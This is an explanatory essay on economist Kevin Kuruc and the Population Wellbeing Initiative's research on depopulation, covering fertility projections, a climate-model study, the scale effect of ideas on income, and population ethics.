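# Kevin Kuruc and the Population Wellbeing Initiative's case against depopulation

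## Who is Kevin Kuruc, and what do PWI and "After the Spike" argue?

Kevin Kuruc is an economist at Middlebury College who studies how the size of the human population affects incomes, technology and the environment. Much of his recent work concerns depopulation, the lasting fall in world population that follows when people have too few children to replace themselves. *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso et al., 2025), which Kuruc co-wrote, finds that depopulation would barely change the course of global warming. He and the economist Maya Eden also built a model to compare a larger population's pressure on natural resources with the benefit of the inventions it would add, and they found that the benefit was greater. In *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (2024), however, Kuruc questioned whether those extra inventions make anyone's life better, so he partly disagrees with his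 own colleagues.

Those colleagues work at the Population Wellbeing Initiative (PWI), a research group at the University of Texas at Austin. Its director, Dean Spears, and Michael Geruso, both economists at the university, published *After the Spike* in July 2025. They argue that depopulation is the most likely future, that stabilization would be better, and that nobody yet knows how to achieve it. Stabilization here means that world population stops falling and holds steady at some size.

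### Kuruc's career and PWI's money

Kuruc earned his doctorate at the University of Texas in 2019 and became an assistant professor at the University of Oklahoma. In 2022 he joined PWI and became an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford. Middlebury College hired him in 2025 and lists him as a continuing PWI research fellow, while he uses the title "Research Affiliate" on his own web page. He also works on farm animals, particularly how economists should count their suffering.

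PWI brings economists and demographers together with philosophers who work on population ethics, the question of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. An older PWI staff page, *People*, lists the philosopher Mark Budolfson as assistant director and Kuruc as managing director.

PWI's best-known donor is Elon Musk, whose foundation gave the University of Texas $10 million in 2021. In its tax filings, the foundation described the gift only as money to "support research programs". Bloomberg linked it to PWI in August 2023 using academic documents and interviews with more than a dozen demographers, according to The College Fix's *Research from the funded group supports Musk's concerns over declining fertility*. The Austin Chronicle also describes the money as support for PWI, which Spears directs.

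The climate paper credits the Musk Foundation and a grant from the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development to the university's Population Research Center. In the disclosures that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes with the paper, Kuruc lists both as past supporters of his work, along with Longview Philanthropy and the Global Priorities Institute. Yet he and Spears each state there that this paper received no funding, and that no funder influenced it or had a right to review it. Both accounts could be true if the credited money paid for the group's work in general, though neither text confirms this. Kuruc's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) also lists support from Longview in 2021 and 2022 for his research on the consequences of low fertility, a Forethought Foundation fellowship in 2021, and Open Philanthropy funding for a workshop on animal welfare in 2023.

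### Why Spears and Geruso expect depopulation

The argument starts from two numbers. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The replacement rate is the total fertility rate at which each generation is as large as the one before. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) explain why the replacement rate is a little above two. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need about 205 births to have 100 daughters, plus one or two more to make up for children who die before adulthood. That gives a replacement rate of roughly 2.05.

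In 2020 the total fertility rate in the United States was 1.66. Nothing about such a society looks extreme. Of nine women, one might have no children, two have one child, five have two and one has three. But 1.66 divided by 2.05 is about 0.81, so each generation is about 81 percent as large as the last. The losses compound:

- after three generations, about 53 percent of the original number remains;
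- after five, about 35 percent;
- after ten, or roughly three centuries, about 12 percent.

For a long time, almost none of this shows up in the size of the population. Each year's births are only a small part of a population born over some ninety years, and past growth has left the world with many young adults, who together have a lot of babies even if each couple has few. The United Nations estimates that births worldwide peaked in 2014, but it expects the population to keep growing until the 2080s. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, gives the example of the United States, where about three quarters of the people who will live there in 2050 were alive before 2026. A 10 percent drop in births from now on would therefore make the 2050 population only 2.5 percent smaller. The same lag would slow any recovery in population if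 births rose again.

World fertility is now about 2.3 children per woman, down from about five in the 1950s, and has been falling for as long as good records exist. Two thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below two. In an interview with Oppenheimer (2025), published as *Making the Case for People*, Spears said that nobody knows the future birth rate, but that no future is more likely than depopulation.

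In *Long-term population projections* (2024), Spears, Sangita Vyas, Gage Weston and Geruso worked out how far the decline could go. They followed the UN's central projection to 2100, leaving out migration. After 2100, they let each country's birth rates rise or fall by 3 percent every five years until the country reached a chosen long-run fertility rate, while life expectancy climbed to 100. Their model tracks every age group in 236 countries and areas as its members age, have children and die.

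If the world's fertility rate settles at 1.66 children per woman and stays there, about 26 billion births remain. About 120 billion have already happened, so about four-fifths of all the births there will ever be would be in the past.

A rough check comes close to that figure. At some 135 million births a year, a 30-year generation is about 4 billion people. If every later generation is 81 percent of the one before, the total over all time is 4 billion divided by 0.19, or about 21 billion. The full projection is higher, as one would expect, since world fertility starts well above 1.66 and takes more than a century to fall that far. The sum also shows why the exact rate matters so little to this result. In Geruso and Spears's essay, the share of all births that have already happened is 77 percent if world fertility settles at 1.8, and 86 percent if it settles at 1.0.

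The pace of decline is more sensitive to the fertility rate. At East Asia's rate of 1.2 children per woman, world population would fall below 1 billion around 2340 and halve again within 40 years, about as fast as it doubled in the middle of the twentieth century. Longer lives would do little to prevent this, because most of the added years come after the age of childbearing.

Spears and colleagues then let fertility climb back to the replacement rate. World population stabilizes, but its final size depends on when the climb begins. If it begins in 2125, the population settles at about 8 billion. If it begins in 2175, the population could settle as low as 2 to 4 billion, depending on how far fertility has fallen by then. Starting from a fertility rate of 1.66, each year of delay reduces the final population by about 0.7 percent, and a 30-year delay reduces it by 19 percent. I think this is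 the paper's most useful result for anyone who wonders why economists should discuss the problem decades before the decline begins.

All of these results assume that fertility stays low, and the model doesn't cover how people would behave once their numbers became very small. The argument therefore depends on whether low fertility can last for centuries. In 27 countries with good records, women born in some year since 1950 averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lifetimes, and in none of these countries has the average returned to two. The demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková estimate a 90 percent chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2250. But the national records cover a few decades, while the projections cover several hundred years. A strong pattern over two generations is decent evidence about the next two generations and much weaker evidence about the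 tenth.

A 2022 paper in *Demography* by Kuruc, Samuel Arenberg, Geruso, Spears and five others shows that the inheritance of high fertility does not by itself guarantee a rebound, though the paper does not rule one out. A common argument for a rebound is that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually outnumber everyone else. The paper, whose abstract the Population Wellbeing Initiative reproduces, points out that fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too, and shows that children copy their parents' family size only imperfectly. If the women of a community average four children, but half of those children leave and have small families, the community keeps two children per woman, slightly too few to replace itself.

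### Why they prefer stabilization, and what they would not do to get it

Spears and Geruso do not name an ideal population. They compare two possible futures for the 22nd century and after, one in which population moves toward a steady size and one in which it keeps shrinking. Geruso told Oppenheimer that the present situation "is not a crisis", since the world's population will keep growing for decades.

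Their case is partly economic. A child who swallows an antibiotic pill uses it up, but the pill's formula is a non-rival idea, meaning one person can use it without leaving less for others. Spears credits the long rise in living standards to such discoveries and the people who made them, and he doubts that a world stuck at its 1800 population of 1 billion would know what we know now. The underlying claim, which economists call the scale effect, is that more people produce more ideas and so raise income per person at any given date. Kuruc questions this claim in his solo paper.

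Spears and Geruso also make an ethical argument that good lives have value in themselves, so the number of lives matters as well as their quality. Someone who cares only about how well people live can accept the economic argument and reject this one. In their 2023 essay, they warn that a disaster that billions of people could withstand might wipe out a population of a few million. They also argue that population decline will come too late to help the climate much.

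The two economists have no program for stabilizing the population, and they do not think anyone has fully explained why birth rates fall. Modern contraception cannot fully explain it, because French birth rates were already falling in the 18th century. The cost of raising children cannot either, because Sweden, Denmark and Finland subsidize childcare and education heavily and have lower birth rates than the United States. Where researchers could measure any effect of government policies, it was small. Geruso thinks organized, subsidized childcare helps the most, but not very much.

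Spears and Geruso reject coercion as both wrong and useless. Spears cites Romania, where the government criminalized abortion in the 1960s and monitored pregnancies. Births roughly doubled for a year or two, but about a decade later the birth rate was close to where it had started. He also denies that stabilization requires a return to unequal gender roles. South Korea has the widest gender pay gap among rich countries and the lowest birth rate, and in India fertility has fallen below replacement although many women do not work outside the home. These cases make it hard to argue that inequality raises birth rates, but they do not prove that equality does, and Spears says the relationship is weak among the other rich countries. He says he and Geruso would endorse only a path that keeps access to contraception and abortion and makes parenting easier for people who choose it.

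### Kuruc's part in the case

Simon & Schuster, the book's publisher, lists Spears and Geruso as its only authors. Kuruc is connected to the book through his research. He wrote the climate paper and the *Demography* paper with both of them, and a 2022 survey of population ethics with Spears and Budolfson. The book's position on climate matches the climate paper's finding. Geruso and Spears thank Kuruc for written comments on their 2023 essay. In his paper on ideas, he thanks them both and cites their book as forthcoming.

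He has also made parts of the argument publicly under his own name. In a 2026 essay, he challenges the environmental case for a smaller population. He wrote it for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, a policy forum that had hosted Spears and Geruso the previous July. He presented an early version of his doubts about the scale effect in a December 2023 talk at the Global Priorities Institute, *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, and presented the later paper at an NBER conference on fertility in 2024. The University of Colorado lists him among the 2026 speakers at its Conference on World Affairs.

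## Would a smaller population help the climate?

Budolfson and colleagues estimate that a smaller population would leave the world less than a tenth of a degree Celsius cooler in 2200. Many people count a cooler planet among the benefits of depopulation, and the researchers agree that fewer people would burn less fuel and so emit less. But they argue that birth rates take generations to change the size of the population, and that by then each person will probably emit much less than people do today.

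### A formula for future emissions

The paper opens with a model simple enough to work by hand. Each year's emissions equal the number of people multiplied by emissions per person. If population grows at a rate g and emissions per person fall at a rate d, yearly emissions shrink at the rate d − g. Adding up all the years to come gives

future emissions = E0 / (d − g),

where E0 is current annual emissions. The formula works only if d is larger than g. Otherwise emissions never die away and the total has no limit.

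Suppose emissions per person fall by 1.8 percent a year and population shrinks by 0.2 percent a year, which would take the world from 8 billion people to about 5.5 billion by 2200. Then d − g is 2 percent, yearly emissions halve by about 2060, and future emissions total 50 times E0. People have already released about 1.7 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 45 years' worth at today's 38 billion tonnes a year, which the team rounds to 50. All-time emissions are therefore about 100 times E0.

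If the population instead holds steady from today, so that g is zero, future emissions rise by 11 percent, to about 55.6 times E0. The paper's linear approximation gives 10 percent. Because half of all-time emissions have already occurred, the all-time total rises by only about 5 percent.

The effect is small because it is delayed. The extra 0.2 percentage points of growth take about 50 years to make the population 10 percent larger, and by then emissions per person have fallen by almost 60 percent. The change in population growth is also large. It would require an immediate 12 percent increase in births worldwide, about three times the largest increase researchers would expect from a one-time payment at birth worth 10 percent of a household's yearly income.

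The result is weaker if emissions per person fall more slowly. If they fell by only 1 percent a year, the same change in population growth would raise the all-time total by about 12 percent.

### The full model

For more realistic numbers, the team turned to DICE, economist William Nordhaus's widely used model of the economy and climate. In DICE, labor, capital and productivity determine output, output causes emissions, and emissions warm the planet. Warming destroys a share of output that grows roughly with the square of the temperature increase.

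The team made three changes to Nordhaus's model. In the team's version, productivity grows faster when there are more workers, because more workers produce more ideas. Only people of working age work, whereas Nordhaus counted everyone as a worker. Emissions from deforestation and other land use rise in proportion to population. In the model, emissions per dollar of output follow the same downward path whatever the population, so a larger population doesn't lower them faster by inventing cleaner energy.

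The depopulation path is the one Spears and his co-authors projected for a long-run fertility rate of 1.66. In the stabilization path, fertility in every country below the replacement rate rises to that rate immediately and stays there. The team knows this is unrealistic but chose it to get an upper bound on the effect. World population in this path eventually settles at about 13.5 billion, well above the 8 billion or fewer that Spears and his co-authors projected if fertility starts to recover in the next century. Even so, the gap between the two paths passes 10 percent only around 2080. It reaches 17 percent in 2100 and 90 percent, or just over 6 billion people, in 2200.

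Under current climate policies, the world warms 4.17°C by 2200 with depopulation and 4.25°C with stabilization. The extra births would mostly come in low-fertility places such as China, where people emit more than average, so the team also ran a version of the model with 11 regions. Warming with stabilization rose to 4.29°C.

The gap depends on how quickly the world cuts emissions. If it cuts them fast enough to keep warming close to 2°C, the two populations produce the same temperature to three decimal places, because net emissions per person reach zero before the populations diverge much. In the team's worst case, warming reaches 5.89°C with depopulation and 6.36°C with stabilization, a difference of 0.47°C. Kuruc's 2026 essay gives a lower figure, up to a third of a degree. *A Quantitative Assessment of the Climate Benefits and Economic Costs* (Kuruc, Vyas and colleagues, 2023), an early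 draft of the paper, gives a similar figure of 0.34°C.

Kuruc adds that a third of a degree would probably be inconsequential in a world already six degrees warmer. That conclusion seems hasty. If damage rises with the square of temperature, the 0.47°C in the revised paper increases the damage by about 17 percent. If six degrees of warming reduced world output by a fifth, the larger population would lose roughly another 3 percent.

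### Income per person

In the main scenario, the extra warming from stabilization raises yearly climate damage in 2200 by under 4 percent. If climate damage took a tenth of world output, that increase would be less than 0.4 percent of output. Productivity is about 3 percent higher with stabilization in 2100 and more than 10 percent higher in 2200. The working-age share of the population also ends up about 2.5 percentage points higher, because a shrinking population has more retirees for each worker. After accounting for climate damage, income per person is eventually higher with stabilization.

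It starts out lower, though, because extra children need food, care and schooling for many years before they work, and for several decades they reduce the share of the population that is working. The team does not combine the early losses and later gains into a single figure, which would require deciding how much weight to give a gain in 2150 relative to a loss in 2040. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades could accept every number in the paper and still prefer fewer births. The team also leaves out the possibility that a society with fewer children would invest more in each of them.

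The team ran 192 versions of the model to see how much the results depended on their modeling choices. They varied climate policy, the climate module, the damage from warming, the link between population and productivity, and the response of emissions to population. In the harshest versions, people are poorer in 2100 than today. In all 192, stabilizing the population eventually leads to higher income per person than depopulation does.

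Agreement across that many versions is less impressive than it seems, because a larger population ends up more productive in all of them. Even the weakest setting, which makes new ideas harder to find, keeps the benefit of having more people to look for them. The temperature result depends only on slow demographic change and falling emissions. The income result also depends on this scale effect, which Kuruc himself questions.

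*How do declining fertility and climate change interact?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes from the slow pace of change that falling fertility will not be a major problem for a long while either. The team's own figures support this for the present century, when the productivity gap reaches only 3 percent, but the gap keeps widening after that.

### If people remove carbon from the air

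In all of these runs, the team did not allow emissions to fall below zero. If people learn to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, a larger population could lead to lower temperatures than a smaller one. The amount of carbon left by earlier generations is fixed, so a larger population would pay less per person to remove it.

Suppose that when net removal begins, the atmosphere holds 600 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide with a larger population than with a smaller one, but the larger population removes 10 billion tonnes more each year. The difference disappears after 60 years, and from then on the atmosphere holds less carbon dioxide with the larger population.

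Those round numbers are illustrative, but DICE gives a similar delay. Its default settings allow net removal from 2150. The team applied the same carbon price to both populations, and the larger, stabilized one eventually removed 17 billion tonnes a year. Temperatures became equal after about 60 years, around 2210, and the stabilized world was cooler from then on. This is a possibility more than a forecast, because the calculation assumes that a larger world would pay as much per tonne as a smaller one, and nobody knows what people in the 23rd century will be willing to pay for.

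### The decarbonization assumption

Most of the climate case depends on emissions per person continuing to fall. The team acknowledges that its result would not have held half a century ago. To justify the rate in its simple example, it cites the United States, where emissions per person fell by more than 2 percent a year from 2000 to 2020. But Gerlagh, Lupi and Galeotti (2023), in *Fertility and climate change*, calculate that worldwide emissions per person rose by 16 percent between 1970 and 2019, while population grew by 108 percent. They attribute three quarters of the growth in emissions to population.

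The full model therefore relies on projections that depart from past trends. Its main scenario follows a 2021 estimate of where current policies lead. Emissions stay above zero for another century, and the world warms by nearly 3.5°C by 2100. Kuruc considers this scenario more pessimistic than current forecasts.

Without such progress, population would matter much more. In a 2021 study, Budolfson and Spears modeled a world with no climate policy and found that large declines in fertility reduced eventual warming from 7.1°C to 6.4°C.

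### Economists who found larger effects

Casey and Galor (2017), in *Is faster economic growth compatible with reductions in carbon emissions?*, estimated that Nigeria's yearly emissions could be 35 percent lower by 2100 if its fertility follows the UN's low projection instead of the medium one. In records from about 150 countries between 1950 and 2010, they found that a 1 percent increase in population was associated with about 1.4 percent more emissions, and a 1 percent increase in income per person with only 0.2 percent more. They applied these estimates to an economic model of Nigeria, in which lower fertility also raised income per person by 15 percent.

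Budolfson and colleagues reply that a large cut in yearly emissions in 2100 has little effect on warming if most emissions have already happened by then. Casey and Galor themselves thought it "highly unlikely" that population policy would be the main driver of emission cuts.

The reply is incomplete because the team did not test a faster fall in fertility in countries where it is high, which is the change Casey and Galor studied. The stabilization path instead raises birth rates where they are low and leaves the population of sub-Saharan Africa almost unchanged until 2100. The steeper response of emissions to population matters less, since multiplying the 0.08°C difference by 1.4 gives about 0.11°C.

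*Directed Technical Change, Environmental Sustainability, and Population Growth* (2019), by the University of Copenhagen economist Peter Kruse-Andersen, models two effects of a larger population. More people raise emissions by producing and consuming more, but they also add researchers who can develop clean technology. In the model, the first effect is larger in the long run even if every researcher works on clean technology, because each further improvement takes more research than the last. With no climate policy and the UN's central population projection, carbon dioxide reaches just over 630 parts per million in 2100, compared with the range of 425 to 520 consistent with the Paris climate agreement. A constant population lowers the figure substantially but still leaves it far above that range.

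Kruse-Andersen published a later version in 2023. The team objects that its high-population scenario has more than 9 billion people of working age in 2100. The top of the UN's 95 percent range is about 5.8 billion people aged 25 to 64, plus perhaps 1.5 billion aged 15 to 24. The objection is fair, but it does not answer a more practical point that Kruse-Andersen makes on LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog. Slower population growth allows a lower carbon tax for any given temperature target, and voters may find a lower tax easier to accept. Budolfson and colleagues use the same emissions per dollar of output in both futures, so they do not calculate how much more a larger population would have to spend to reach the same temperature. The two sides agree on timing. In the 2019 paper, the UN's population scenarios produce similar carbon levels for the next 50 years.

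*Fertility and climate change*, by Gerlagh and colleagues, estimates what each additional child costs everyone else through climate change. If governments tax carbon and support family planning, the cost is about 22,000 euros, roughly the value of 4.6 tonnes of emissions a year, at 80 euros a tonne, for somewhat less than a century. Without a carbon tax, the cost rises to 88,000 euros. World population peaks at 11.6 billion in the paper if governments adopt both policies. With carbon taxes alone, it peaks at 14.6 billion, because the taxes reduce income and poorer parents have more children.

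The team replies that these scenarios diverge too widely too early. They range from 8 to 12 billion people in 2060, while the UN's 95 percent range for that year is 9.7 to 10.7 billion. The fourfold rise in the cost per child also supports the team's main point by showing how much the harm depends on climate policy. Productivity in this model grows at a fixed rate, so an additional child cannot raise it by contributing ideas. When Gerlagh (2022) included research in a separate model, children made other families better off on average in most cases, with a median benefit of 22,000 euros per child.

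### Taxpayers, rules and older voters

Kuruc goes further in the second half of his Aspen essay, arguing that depopulation could make environmental problems harder to solve, though he calls that whole discussion "necessarily speculative". The essay came out in February 2026 and by April was a chapter in *Demographic Headwinds*, edited by Melissa Kearney and Luke Pardue.

Kuruc's most concrete argument is that some climate costs are fixed. A sea wall costs the same whether the United States has 100 million people or a billion, so each taxpayer pays less in a larger population. He applies the same reasoning to removing carbon from the air. The sea wall is the weaker example, because a smaller population might have fewer coastal neighborhoods to defend.

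Kuruc also argues that rules protect shared resources better than low numbers do. Where anyone can hunt or fish freely, each person gains from taking more and everyone shares the loss. He notes that, according to the leading theory, tiny bands of early humans hunted many large mammals to extinction. But large modern populations have cleaned up their air and water when governments required it. Kuruc also gives a case where numbers do matter. If the yearly fish catch is limited, a smaller population gets more fish per person, and voters may accept the limit more readily.

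Kuruc doubts that a shrinking population would adopt such rules. He expects it to be poorer, and richer societies devote a larger share of their resources to the environment. It would also be older, and surveys find that young people worry more about the environment. He adds that the young have more to lose from damage that builds up over decades. But the surveys compare people of different ages at one moment. If today's young adults keep their concerns as they age, older voters in 2060 may care more about the climate than older voters do now.

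### Wildlife and other harms

Climate is only one way population affects the environment. *Climate Change, Population Growth, and Population Pressure*, another NBER working paper, finds that projected population growth this century would reduce incomes by more than even extreme climate change, because more people would share the same natural resources. Kuruc considers this pressure on resources minor in modern economies, since natural resources account for only a small share of world income.

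However, income is a poor measure of what happens to wildlife. Budolfson and colleagues state that their main analysis does not cover biodiversity, animals, or air and water pollution other than carbon. The 2023 draft included a check on air pollution, which did not change the conclusions, but neither version estimates the loss of wildlife habitat. Kuruc's claim that there is "little environmental justification for preferring a smaller population" is therefore broader than his evidence.

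The timing argument may not apply to habitat. Net emissions per person can fall to zero, but people will probably always need some land to grow food. A population 90 percent larger in 2200 could need much more farmland, and would keep needing it. In the model, emissions from clearing land rise in proportion to population, but the lost forest has no value beyond its carbon.

Depopulation would still come too late for species that die out this century, because the population won't have fallen much by then. Kuruc's answer for the species that survive is stronger rules, such as limits on clearing forest. As in his fish example, the fewer people there are to feed, the less each gives up when a government sets land aside.

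## Do more people make each life better?

In Budolfson and colleagues' climate model, stabilizing the population eventually makes people richer, largely because more people produce more ideas. This scale effect has been central to theories of economic growth since a 1990 paper by the economist Paul Romer.

Some historical evidence supports the theory. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, compared societies that had no way to exchange technology and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. In 2022, the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the theory to a shrinking population and showed that economic growth eventually stops if the decline continues. Kuruc (2024) explains this result in *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History*, an early version of his paper on ideas.

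### Ideas against scarce resources

A larger population also has to share the same land, timber and fish. Eden and Kuruc (2023), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, weigh the two effects in one model. They suppose that population settles at some size, and ask whether people would be richer if it settled at a slightly larger size. Stable populations of any size have the same birth rate and mix of ages, so the costs of raising children and supporting retirees do not affect the comparison.

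Output in the model is

Y = A × F(N, K, E),

where A is productivity, N is labor, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and E is natural resources. If N, K and E all double, output doubles. But nobody can double the land. When only people and machines double, output less than doubles, and income per person falls unless productivity rises.

Eden and Kuruc use resource owners' earnings to measure this loss. Kuruc explains why in his 2026 essay. If farmland were so scarce that most people were close to starving, they would spend nearly everything on food, and much of that money would go to landowners. Where food is cheap, landowners earn little, which suggests that more land per person would add little to income.

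Over the past 50 years, owners of natural resources received between 2.5 and 7.5 percent of world income. Kuruc estimates that a 1 percent smaller population would therefore raise income per person by about 0.05 percent, counting only the extra resources each person would have. In the United States, the owners' share is below 1 percent. Even if it were 1 percent, the population would have to fall by more than 60 percent for the extra resources to make each person 1 percent richer.

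Ideas work in the other direction. In the model,

growth rate of A = α × N^λ / A^β − δ.

Here α measures how productive people are at research. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much a larger population speeds up discovery in a given year. At λ = 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress. β (beta) sets how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. δ (delta) is the share of knowledge that people forget or stop using each year. With a constant population, productivity climbs until new discoveries only replace lost knowledge. At that point, a population 1 percent larger has productivity λ/β percent higher.

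In a revised version, Eden and Kuruc (2024) put λ/β at about 0.3 and the resource share at about 0.03. With those values, one percent more people would raise long-run income per person by about 0.27 percent. If the same ratio held over larger changes, doubling the population would raise income per person by about a fifth. In the 2023 version, they estimated that one percent more people would raise it by 0.17 to 0.8 percent, including the effect of the extra capital that a more productive economy would build.

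The resource share would have to rise about tenfold to reverse the result. Eden and Kuruc consider that unlikely, because the share has shown no trend since 1970 even though world population doubled and the use of farmland, fresh water and timber grew much more slowly. If resources had become a bottleneck, their owners should have captured more of world income. However, Eden and Kuruc also discuss the possibility that the share stayed flat because inventors kept finding ways to use less of whatever was becoming scarce. If so, the past share would be a poor guide to a future with fewer such inventions.

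They also assume that a larger population leaves the total supply of resources unchanged. If more people shrank the supply instead, each additional 1 percent of people would have to reduce it by nearly 10 percent to cancel the benefit of those people's ideas.

The time scale is a bigger limitation. If λ is 1, β is about 3 and people lose 0.1 percent of knowledge a year, an economy near its final level would take roughly 230 years to get half the gain from a larger population.

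### Counting person-years instead of dates

Eden and Kuruc compare incomes at the same date. In *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, Kuruc compares people at the same place in the order of human history. He begins with the economist Edmund Phelps, who wrote in 1968 that he would not rerun history with half the population, for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc answers that if every birth has the same small chance of producing a Mozart, halving the population only delays him. Since it also halves the number of people living in each year before he arrives, the same number of people, on average, live without his music.

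The formal version sets λ to 1 and ignores lost knowledge:

growth rate of A = θ × N / A^β,

where θ (theta) combines the share of people doing research with their productivity at it. Rearranging the equation shows that A^β rises by the same amount, β × θ, with every person-year lived. If i is the number of person-years that people have lived so far, and A0 is productivity at the start, then

A(i) = (β × θ × i + A0^β)^(1/β).

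This is Kuruc's Proposition 1. Neither the date nor the size of the population appears on the right-hand side. Technology is the same in the trillionth person-year whether humanity reaches it in 100 years or 1,000, and this holds however quickly ideas become harder to find.

In Kuruc's main example, 20 billion people each live for 100 years, and an invention takes 1 trillion person-years of work. In one history, 10 billion people live in the first century and 10 billion in the second. The invention arrives after 100 years, so the first group never has it and the second has it all their lives. In the other, all 20 billion live at the same time. The invention arrives after 50 years, so everyone has it for half their life. In both histories, people live 1 trillion person-years without the invention and 1 trillion with it.

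The average person-year is no better in the second history, but some people gain and others lose. The 10 billion who would have lived in the first century anyway gain 50 years with the invention, and the 10 billion who would have come later lose 50. People alive today therefore have a selfish reason to want more births, because more discoveries would happen during their lives. An egalitarian might also prefer the second history because it spreads the benefit evenly.

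Kuruc is now preparing a substantially revised version of the paper with a co-author, Loren Fryxell.

### Market size, crowded research and lost knowledge

The result depends on a constant share of people doing research. A larger market might change that share, because a company is more likely to look for a cure if 1,000 people have a disease than if 10 do. In Kuruc's model, workers can either earn a wage or search for an idea to sell. In a larger market, the idea sells for more, but companies also need more workers to make the product, so wages rise by the same proportion. The share of people who choose research is therefore the same at any population size. It equals 1/ε, where ε (epsilon) measures how readily buyers switch between products.

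Population growth can strengthen the incentive to innovate, because a patent is worth more if there will be more customers later. Kuruc sets growth aside as irrelevant to the choice between two stable populations, but it matters when comparing a stable population with a shrinking one, and the evidence on its effect conflicts. Inokuma and Sánchez (2025), in *From Population Growth to TFP Growth*, calculate that slowing population growth lowers US productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points between 1970 and 2060, because more firms are old. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, find that lower birth rates are associated with faster productivity growth, which they attribute to labor-saving technology that makes up for a shortage of young workers.

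The value of λ matters more for Kuruc's result. People alive at the same time may solve the same problem twice, which would put λ below 1. At 0.75, which other growth economists have used, doubling the population speeds up yearly progress by only 68 percent. Progress per person-year falls by 16 percent, so each person-year has worse technology in the larger population. If people instead help one another enough to push λ above 1, a larger population does improve lives, which is the usual conclusion.

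Kuruc knows of no strong evidence on which effect is larger today. Turner and Weil (2025), in *Are Big Cities Important for Economic Growth?*, estimate that US output in 2010 would have been only 8 percent lower if no city had exceeded a million people since 1900. This suggests that bringing inventors together raises output only modestly, although spreading Americans across more cities is different from adding people to the world. However, *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a working paper on growth models, calls severely diminishing returns to research "empirically questionable", which is a reason not to set λ far below 1.

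If knowledge is gradually lost, people benefit from living soon after a discovery, and a larger population fits more lives into those years. When Kuruc combines this effect with λ = 0.75, the larger population has less knowledge available per person-year if 0.1 percent of knowledge is lost each year, but more if 0.3 percent is lost. Nobody can currently measure the loss precisely enough to choose between those rates.

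Lost knowledge also helps reconcile this paper with the one Kuruc wrote with Eden. In their equation, if knowledge is lost at any steady rate, productivity eventually stops rising, and a larger population has a higher ceiling. After enough person-years, the smaller population is stuck at a level the larger one has passed. A larger population then improves lives even by Kuruc's measure and with λ below 1, provided humanity lasts long enough to approach the ceiling.

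### How history ends

Even if a larger population leaves the quality of each year of life unchanged, it could still allow more people to live in total. Whether it does depends on what eventually ends human history.

Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone in 1,000 years. A constant population of 5 billion would live 5 trillion person-years before then, and a population of 10 billion would live 10 trillion. The first 5 trillion are equally good in both cases. The larger population then lives 5 trillion more with better technology than anyone before, so the average quality of life over all of history is higher too. Kuruc points out that doubling the population has the same effect as delaying the asteroid until twice as many people have lived. Anyone who welcomed the delay would presumably care much more about the additional lives than about the higher average.

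Now suppose that a future technology, such as advanced artificial intelligence (one of Kuruc's examples), will kill everyone as soon as people invent it. If λ is 1, people invent it after a fixed number of person-years, so a larger population reaches it sooner and the total number of people who ever live stays the same. If λ is above 1, a larger population invents it after fewer person-years, so fewer people ever live.

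Kuruc cites a 2023 forecasting tournament in which people with a record of accurate predictions put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent. They attributed only 0.004 percentage points of that to natural causes. Specialists in the various risks put the total at 6 percent and gave the same figure for natural causes. These are guesses about events with no precedent, but they attribute much more of the risk to technology than to natural threats such as asteroids.

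Technology can also make people safer, in which case a larger population again has the advantage. In his 2023 talk, Kuruc mentioned the philosopher William MacAskill's worry that stagnation would keep humanity in a dangerous period for longer. Crowding could instead raise the risk of extinction, for example by causing ecological collapse. Even then, a larger population would reduce the total number of people who ever live only if doubling the population more than doubled the yearly chance of extinction.

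In the model Kuruc considers most likely, a larger population only speeds up history. But in several other models it also raises the number of people who will ever live, so he concludes that larger populations probably increase the expected number.

Depopulation differs from Kuruc's neutral comparison, in which the smaller population eventually lives through as many person-years as the larger one, because a population that shrinks forever never catches up. Spears and his co-authors project 26 billion future births at a fertility rate of 1.66. If each of those people lived 100 years, they would live 2.6 trillion person-years in total. A stable population of 8 billion would live that many in about 325 years and could then continue. Kuruc therefore reads Jones's result more as a warning about extinction than about stagnation, since growth in Jones's model ends only when nobody is left to have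 ideas.

### The value of additional lives

Kuruc's result means that ideas are no longer a clear reason to want more people for someone who cares only about how well people live. Spears and Geruso's case therefore depends more on their claim that additional good lives are valuable in themselves.

Kuruc cites a 2024 paper, co-written by Jones, which finds that population growth added much more to human welfare over the past six decades than rising living standards did. But that result depends on counting each additional life as a benefit, so it cannot persuade anyone who disputes that premise.

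The main ethical objection is that creating a person does not benefit anyone, because a child who is never conceived does not exist to miss out on life. On this view, which philosophers call person-affecting, one future is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. This fits how most people think about couples who decide not to have children, since they wrong no child by doing so. But most people also believe it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to suffer terribly, even though that child, if never conceived, would not exist to benefit from being spared. Defenders of the objection have to explain why a future person's suffering counts against creating them if their happiness does not count in favor.

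Simply adding up the value of lives leads to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Kuruc signed a 2021 statement, organized through the Population Wellbeing Initiative, which argues that this implication is not enough to reject a theory. The problem is also only loosely related to the choice between stabilization and depopulation, because neither of Kuruc's models gives much reason to think that stabilizing the population would make lives barely worth living.

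### Richer dates and better lives

Kuruc accepts that a larger population can have higher income per person at a given date, as it eventually does in the climate paper. When λ is 1 and people lose no knowledge, the larger population is more productive only because its people have lived more person-years by that date. A smaller population would reach the same productivity later, with fewer people alive each year until then, unless it died out first.

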